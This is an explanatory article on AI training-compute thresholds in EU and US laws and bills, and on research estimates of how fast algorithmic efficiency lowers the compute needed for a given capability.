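# Keeping compute thresholds meaningful as algorithmic efficiency improves

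## What is a training-compute threshold, and why does better software weaken it?

A training-compute threshold is the amount of calculation used in training above which a legal duty, a presumption or a ban applies to an AI model. Training a modern model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, and lawmakers use the total as a rough stand-in for how capable the finished model will be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 steps, and California law sets a threshold of 10^26. But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with fewer steps. A threshold that matched the most advanced models when lawmakers chose it can therefore correspond to a quite different level of ability a few years later.

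### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, rather than its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip. Its rated speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week, and longer in practice because real runs fall short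 of the rated speed.

Developers do not need to tally the steps one by one. For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of the model's parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes during training.

The 6 comes from counting the operations for each token, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for a training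 run of D tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left out some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, because it was a small part of the total for the models they studied.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model of July 2024, makes a convenient check because the company published all the figures. It has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

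C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is also 3.8 × 10^25, which puts the model above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network, so N is the number of parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates the compute of such models this way. A developer can therefore make the whole model much larger without a matching rise in N. D covers every token processed, including repeats, as in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), so training on the same text four times makes D four times as large.

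So the count is an estimate, and Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring it. They did not think the fine details were critical while the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. The bigger dispute is over which stages of a model's development to count.

### Why count operations at all

Arithmetic is not dangerous in itself. The case for counting it rests on an observed regularity that researchers call scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how far off the predictions are on average. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grew. For compute the curve was roughly

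L ∝ C^(−0.05)

which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and a further tenfold lowers it by 11 per cent of what remains. The relation assumes a well-chosen model size and enough data. It held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, but it is a fit to experiments, and nothing guarantees that it will go on holding. A current textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still presents the relation between loss and compute, data and model size as a power law.

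Lawmakers care about harm rather than loss. Heim and Koessler describe three separate correlations that link compute to risk: compute with loss, loss with capabilities (what the model can actually do), and capabilities with risk. Only the first is close to smooth. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. That may well be so, but often only the right answer is useful. Risk also depends on more than capabilities, including who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, good enough for a first filter that picks out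 models for closer examination, but not for deciding which precautions a developer must take.

This measure is crude, and its advantages are mostly practical. A developer chooses N and D before the run starts, so it knows roughly what the total will be. This matters for duties that have to begin early, such as protecting a model against theft. A thief may take the model during training, so waiting to test the finished model would be too late.

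Inspectors can also check the total afterwards. Cloud companies bill their customers by the chip-hour, and an inspector can estimate the number of operations from chip-hours without seeing the developer's code or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that come from a very concentrated supply chain.

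Large training runs are also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million. Those figures cover only chip rental for the final large run, at an hourly price they call optimistic. University groups and most small companies fall below a threshold that high, so they don't need a written exemption.

Finally, compute is hard to game. A developer trying to avoid a rule based on test scores might be able to lower its model's score on one benchmark without making the model much weaker. Cutting training compute while using the same method does make the model weaker.

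### The same ability for fewer operations

Training methods do change, though, and two models with almost the same compute are a clear example. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and took 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and took 5.63 × 10^23, about 3 per cent more, according to the table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Chinchilla was the better model, but a regulator who had only the FLOP counts would have taken the two for equals. Chinchilla was better because its developers divided the compute differently between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found instead that the best choice for Gopher's budget was a model four times smaller, trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla was trained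 to test that prediction, using 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 for each parameter.

Such gains come from dividing the budget better, and also from new architectures, better training algorithms and better data. Researchers call all of these algorithmic progress. "Better software" is a fair shorthand as long as it includes the data. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that Llama 3's architecture is very similar to that of its predecessors, and credits the improvement mainly to the quality and variety of the training text and to the larger scale of the run.

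The scaling law also helps explain why modest improvements in method can save a lot of compute. Loss falls so slowly as compute rises that even a small reduction in loss takes much more compute. Suppose a new method lowers the loss by 5 per cent at the same compute. With the exponent of 0.05 above, a developer using the old method would need about 2.8 times the compute to reach the same loss.

The effect on a threshold is a matter of simple division. Let C0 be the compute needed today to reach some capability K, and let g be the efficiency factor, the number of times less compute the same capability needs after one year. After t years the requirement is

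C(t) = C0 / g^t

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 27 times less compute (3 × 3 × 3) in three years, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could then build a model with that capability while staying well below both the European and Californian thresholds. Equivalently, a training run of 10^26 FLOP three years from now would achieve what 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP would achieve with today's methods. Researchers call this second figure the run's effective compute.

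The outcome depends heavily on g, as a few values show for the same starting point of 10^26 FLOP:

| Efficiency factor g | Compute needed after three years | Time until the need falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

Estimates of the true value of g vary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a doubling of efficiency every nine months, which makes g about 2.5. The last column of the table also shows how long a safety margin lasts. A legislature that sets its threshold at a tenth of the compute now needed for the capability it worries about gains about two years if g is 3, and one year if g is 10.

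The formula simplifies a good deal. It treats g as constant from year to year, though there is no strong reason to expect that. It also uses a single g for all abilities, though the compute needed for programming skill and for knowledge of virology may fall at different rates. Finally, it covers only abilities that some model has already reached. It doesn't predict what the largest training run of a future year will be able to do, since the biggest developers can combine better methods with more compute.

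Heim and Koessler are fairly unconcerned about efficiency gains. They regard them as natural progress, distinct from deliberate attempts to get around a rule, and expect the link between compute and risk to shift gradually. The distinction is sound for judging whether a developer has behaved badly, but it does little for the threshold. A model with capability K that took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train falls outside a rule set at 10^26 FLOP, whether or not its developer was trying to avoid the rule.

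Cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, which is a factor of about 2.7 over three years. Combined with the 27-fold saving from better methods, this means a capability that cost $70 million in chip time would cost a little under $1 million three years later. On these assumptions, three years would be enough for quite a few small developers to come within reach of building something of concern. Exempting them had looked safe because they could not afford to do so.

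### Shavit's statement of the problem

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) includes an early discussion of where such thresholds should come from. The paper is about how governments could verify compliance with an agreed rule on large training runs. In the proposed system, AI chips would save occasional snapshots of the model in training, developers would keep a record of each run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to confirm that the records account for the snapshots.

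Besides a cap on total compute, Shavit wrote that such inspections could support rules on the training data, the share of training done by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), benchmark results, or combinations of these. He held that the numbers in any rule should be based on the capabilities of the resulting models. He conceded that nobody could yet do this properly, because extrapolations from scaling laws could not reliably predict a model's practical capabilities, and he left the search for principled ways of choosing thresholds to future work.

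Even before g matters, C0 is hard to set. A regulator who wants to act before a capability appears has to guess how much compute will produce it. Once a model has shown the capability, the figure is known, at least for the methods of that moment, but by then the model exists. An error in the first guess matters as much as slow updating. If g is 3, setting the threshold ten times too high weakens it about as much as leaving a correct threshold unchanged for two years.

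Shavit discusses algorithmic progress only briefly. In an appendix, he expects algorithmic progress and better chips to keep reducing the number of chips that any specific capability requires, and he suggests that governments could compensate by gradually extending enforcement to smaller quantities of compute. He does not say how fast or by what procedure. Elsewhere he acknowledges that inspectors would have to sample more chips to keep policing what he calls a "fixed-capability training run". According to his table, inspectors with ten million chips to watch would need some 6,000 chip inspections a year to catch runs of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and some 77,000 to catch runs of about 10^25.

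He also says the scheme depends on large-scale training remaining necessary for the most advanced models, and he reports intense disagreement in the field about whether it will. He suggests that the runs of greatest concern to society may be those near the frontier, meaning the largest of their time, which should stay easy to detect. If that is right, it matters less that older capabilities can be trained with less compute, because attention moves on to the newest models. This is less reassuring when the worry is a particular ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, which remains just as harmful when it takes less compute to train.

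## Which laws and bills use a compute threshold?

Shavit left the search for a principled threshold to future work, and lawmakers have since chosen round numbers. Almost every American rule or bill uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, which comes from an executive order of October 2023. Developers who cross a threshold usually have to test, document and report, but are seldom barred from releasing the model.

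| Rule | Training compute | What crossing it triggers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties on testing, incidents and security | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines on the AI Act | 10^23, as an indicator | Treatment as a general-purpose model, with documentation duties | In use since August 2025 |
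| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26, unpublished models only | Licence to export the trained model | Rescission announced May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; more duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 |
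| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Much the same, plus outside audits of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| US Senate bill S. 2938 | 10^26 | No release without taking part in federal evaluation | Introduced September 2025 |
| US House FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Safety framework and audits, depending on company size | In committee, September 2026 |
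| Anthropic's proposed framework | 10^25, plus a revenue or spending test | Testing, publication and independent evaluation | Company proposal, June 2026; draft bill reported in October |

### Europe's two numbers

The AI Act defines systemic risk by capability and uses compute only as evidence of capability. Under Article 51(1), which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51(2), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

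So the threshold mainly determines who has to make the case. A developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, and may try to show that the model is an exception. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it has to justify doing so. Developers of models in this class must test them, including with deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft.

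General-purpose models outside that class have lighter duties, chiefly documentation, but the European Commission still had to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, give an "indicative criterion". According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025), a model meets it if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

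The Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10^22, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the tenfold increase means fewer models are presumed to be general-purpose. Freshfields also stresses that the criterion is loose. A model below 10^23 can still qualify if it is competent at a wide range of tasks, and a speech-transcription model above 10^23 is not general-purpose because it does only one narrow task.

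The Commission associated 10^23 FLOP with a model of about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the 6ND formula, a model of that size would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Larger models easily exceed the threshold. Gopher and Chinchilla, for example, each used more than 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The indicator is meant to distinguish general-purpose models from narrow ones, not to identify dangerous models.

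### The executive order and the export rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about the training of any model that used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including how they protected the model and how it performed in safety tests. Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, and including them meant that developers could not avoid the requirement just by using chips with a different number format. The 10^26 threshold was to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions.

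For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses or the make-up of proteins, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. Such models are much smaller than language models, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of them. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

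The order also set a threshold for computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second at their theoretical maximum. A cluster that actually ran at that rate would complete a 10^26-operation training run in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no later federal rule has restored the biological threshold.

A few days before that, the Commerce Department had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule mostly about chips. It also required a licence to send the weights (the trained parameters) of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. It exempted models whose developers had already published the weights, and any closed model less capable than the best open one. The second exemption would have covered more closed models as the best open model improved. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the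 department announced that it was rescinding the framework.

No binding federal rule has replaced either measure. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump mainly asked developers for voluntary early access to their models, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026).

### One definition in three states

State legislators continued to use the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models above that threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but places much lighter requirements on developers.

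SB 53 calls anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish certain information when they release the model. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Compute used for later training or fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains.

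New York's original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the larger model was covered and the smaller one's compute cost more than $5 million.

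Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a 10^26 FLOP run costs $70 million. At that rate, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost test was somewhat harder to meet than the compute test. It would also have moved in the wrong direction over time, because cheaper chips would have let developers train larger models before the law applied. The distillation provision covered much smaller runs, since $5 million buys roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold.

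The amended RAISE Act drops both tests. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, and Pozza, Scott and White report that the amendments passed the second chamber on 11 March 2026. The amended definition, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The heavier duties now depend on California's $500 million revenue test, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The change simplified compliance for companies operating in both states, but it also removed the only provision in the three state laws aimed at a well-known way of giving a model strong abilities with little training compute.

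Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the enacted thresholds as 10^26 operations and $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them materially identical to those of California and New York. The version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly as *SB0315* also covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a model above the compute threshold, so a developer can come under the law before training finishes.

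The state laws differ more in their duties than in their thresholds. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. Illinois also allows 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the same limit for New York and 15 days for California.

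In all three states, a company's revenue matters only if it trains a model above the compute threshold. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in sales has no duties under these definitions if every model it trains uses 10^26 operations or fewer.

### Proposals in Congress

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the strictest of the federal bills in September 2025. Its main provision, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, would bar anyone from deploying a system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

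The FRONTIER Act has a broader group of sponsors. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft whose safety provisions used the states' pairing of 10^26 and $500 million, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). They then split the draft into separate bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, keeps 10^26 and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it, but it classifies companies differently. A large frontier developer must, over the preceding 36 months, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. A "very large" developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion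 on AI development over the same period, and a licensed outside body would also assess whether its precautions are adequate.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it passed in that form, the country would have a single 10^26 threshold, which officials could raise but not lower.

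Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a lower threshold. Its framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), would cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research and development budget exceeds $1 billion. It would therefore cover a laboratory that trains such a model and spends $2 billion a year on AI research but has no revenue yet. That laboratory would fall outside the "large" category in all three states because it has no revenue, and outside the FRONTIER Act's because that bill requires both revenue and spending.

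In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft bill. The company told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in its framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft a translation of those ideas into legislative language, in a statement that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted. The bill therefore likely includes the framework's 10^25 threshold, but this is not certain. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) cites the June framework rather than the draft to explain who would be covered, and mentions only "very large models" without a figure.

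### Why 10^25 and 10^26?

GPT-4 was the leading model while European and American officials were choosing their thresholds, so it is the obvious one to compare with them. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the European Commission explained that the 10^25 threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, naming GPT-4 and, as a likely case, Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. A year later, the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) repeated that the initial threshold was there "to capture the most advanced models", which only a handful of companies were then developing. By then, these models also included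 Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission never claimed that a specific danger begins at 10^25, and it expected the set of models covered to change as the technology did.

Executive Order 14110 contained no explanation for its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that level in October 2023, when the order was issued, so the duty to report would begin with the next generation of models. Heim and Koessler put the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. At that rate, going from GPT-4's estimated compute to 10^26 would take a little over a year.

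American drafters since then have mostly kept the figure, and the three state laws and both congressional bills also use the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The findings in California's SB 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Anthropic supported SB 53, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had regarded 10^26 as a starting point, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

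The Commission chose 10^25 in 2023 because hardly any model was above it. Anthropic proposed the same number in 2026 as an estimate of where danger could begin, but published no calculation to support it. In its framework, Anthropic bases the thresholds on its current understanding of how much training compute a potentially dangerous model needs, and warns that this amount may fall.

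## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Anthropic warned that training a dangerous model may come to require less compute, but it didn't say how quickly. Researchers' central estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from 1.7x a year for image classifiers in the 2010s to about 60x a year for language models between 2023 and 2025. For today's language models, around 10x a year is a fair guess, but it is hard to rule out either 2x or 50x.

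Some studies report the efficiency factor g directly. Others report a halving time, which is the number of months, T, in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. The conversion is

g = 2^(12/T)

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 16, 9 or 8 months, it falls by about 1.7x, 2.5x or 2.8x a year. If it falls by 6x, 16x or 60x a year, it halves about every 4.6, 3 or 2 months.

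### Early measurements on image classifiers

The most direct method is to train newer designs until they match an old result, and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs from scratch, mostly using public code, until each one did at least as well. They calculated the operations each design used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the collection.

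GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet to match its performance, MobileNet (2017) needed 11 times less, and EfficientNet-b0 (2019) needed 44 times less. EfficientNet-b0 made 22 times fewer passes through the images and did half as much arithmetic in each pass. A 44-fold reduction over seven years is 1.7x a year, or a halving about every 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown gave no confidence interval, but they showed how much the measured reduction in compute depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, the reduction would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold. Over seven years, that lowers the annual rate only from 1.7x to 1.6x.

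Annual rates calculated from short periods are much less reliable. According to OpenAI's post about the study, a rerun of OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, surpassed the original three months later with a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be 625x, which should not be taken as a trend. In machine translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold over three years, or about 4x a year. OpenAI declined to speculate about whether such rates would continue.

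An estimate based on a single target also depends on how hard that target is, as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* describes. If the target is easy, early designs can reach it with a little more compute, so the improvement in methods looks small. If it is hard, early designs might need almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the progress appears to come from better methods. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results to separate the effects of more compute, more data and better algorithms. They estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to a 2.5x reduction each year, with a range of 1.4x to 8x.

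### A scaling law with a clock in it

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly taken from published papers. About 231 of the models had all the data the analysis required: publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text, and loss on one of three standard collections of test text.

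They did not retrain old models to a common target. Their starting point was the scaling law from the Chinchilla work:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, and N and D are again the parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text. The other two terms are the errors that come from having a finite model and a finite amount of text. Ho and colleagues then let both errors shrink with time:

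L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−p×t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−q×t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date. The constants p and q measure how quickly better methods reduce each error when N and D stay the same. In practice, the researchers dropped E, because their data could not pin it down and it made no difference to the halving time.

The halving time comes out of the fitted constants in two steps. After t years, a model with N parameters does as well as an old one with N × e^(p×t/α) parameters. This "effective" size doubles once p×t/α reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. The same reasoning applies to the training text, so the two doubling times are

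T_N = (α / p) × ln 2 and T_D = (β / q) × ln 2

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so gains in model size and in data multiply, and their growth rates add:

1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D

To take invented numbers, if effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. In other words, the compute needed to reach a given loss would halve every 8 months.

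From the real data, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a fall of 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x, and later writers usually round it to 3x. Ho and colleagues also tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each on models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months but a far wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to 1.6x to 256x a year.

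The study covers only pre-training, the first large training run on general data, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning and from training models to reason at length before answering. It also measures how well models predict text rather than how well they perform other tasks.

Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since become more doubtful about the figure. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, he keeps the central estimate of 3x but recalculates the interval on updated data as 1.5x to 64x. He also concedes that the equation treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

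### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on old test texts is a poor measure of skill in programming or advanced mathematics, and benchmarks for those skills soon stop being useful. Weak models score near zero on a hard test and strong models score near 100 per cent on an easy one, so neither test helps to compare models released several years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers took part.

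The method resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its ability, θ, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty, d, and another, s, for how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

score = σ(s × (θ − d))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50 per cent. The researchers fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Most models had taken only some of the tests, but there was enough overlap to link the easy old benchmarks to the hard new ones. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, 2.65.

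This scale doesn't depend on compute or dates, so the researchers brought those in afterwards with a second equation:

θ = k × ln C + b

C is training compute, k is the ability gained from additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which were trained the same way, gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's ability. Fixing k then gave a value of b for every model with known compute. Among the leading models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year.

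If b rises by 0.297, ln C can fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, without any loss of ability. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

That 6x depends heavily on k, and the estimate of k comes from twelve models, four each from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The Llama 2 models alone would give 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone 20x. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

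They also tried several other approaches:

- Estimating k from all the models with known compute gave 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.1x to 6.5x. This is probably too low, because larger models also tended to be newer and better made, and the calculation credits some of that improvement to compute.
- Adding models that had learned from the outputs of stronger ones, which the main analysis left out, gave about 5x.
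- Following the models with the best algorithms and data, rather than the most capable models, gave 9x.
- Looking directly for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute gave a median of about 10x, but the individual results ranged from 2x to 400x.

The researchers considered the direct comparison unreliable and put it in an appendix. A few weeks later, another group used the same kind of comparison as its main method.

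### MIRI's 16x to 60x

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, has proposed an international ban on training above a compute threshold, so the speed of this decline matters a great deal to its plans. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of its technical governance team, estimates catch-up progress: the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Scher proceeded as follows:

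1. He took training-compute estimates from Epoch AI, keeping only those that Epoch rated "confident" or "likely". For capability he used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
2. He marked off levels on the index at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 65.
3. At each level, he went through the models that had reached it in order of release, and kept every model that had used less compute than all those before it.
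4. He drew a best-fit line through these record-setters, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line is the annual rate for that level.
5. He combined the slopes into one figure.

At level 20, for example, the line starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and passes through eight record-setters, the last from July 2025. Its slope corresponds to 8.6x a year. The median over all levels is 16x. Scher also calculated a weighted average of 57x, which he rounds to 60x. He chose the weights himself, mainly to favour levels with more record-setters.

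The gap between 16x and 60x is largely due to level 45, where the line falls at 30,000x a year. That line covers less than seven months of 2025 and begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but as Scher points out, methods had not improved tenfold in a week. The median is the better figure because leaving out level 45 hardly changes it, while his weighted average drops from 57x to about 25x.

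As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used a tenth of the training compute, and did better on most tests when allowed to reason before answering. A tenfold reduction in that time is a rate of about 40x a year. But the newer model generates many more tokens per answer, so some of the compute has moved from training to use.

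One reader of the full post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argued that most of the result came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, both widely seen as inefficient. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average was 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the reader withdrew the claim. The reader still thought the method gave too high a rate, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress.

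The starting points for levels 5, 10 and 15 also make the later fall in compute look steeper than it was. Each line starts from GPT-4, which scores 21.5 on the index, because it is the first model in the data to pass that level. Weaker models had probably passed some of these levels earlier with less compute, but they lack either a compute estimate or a score.

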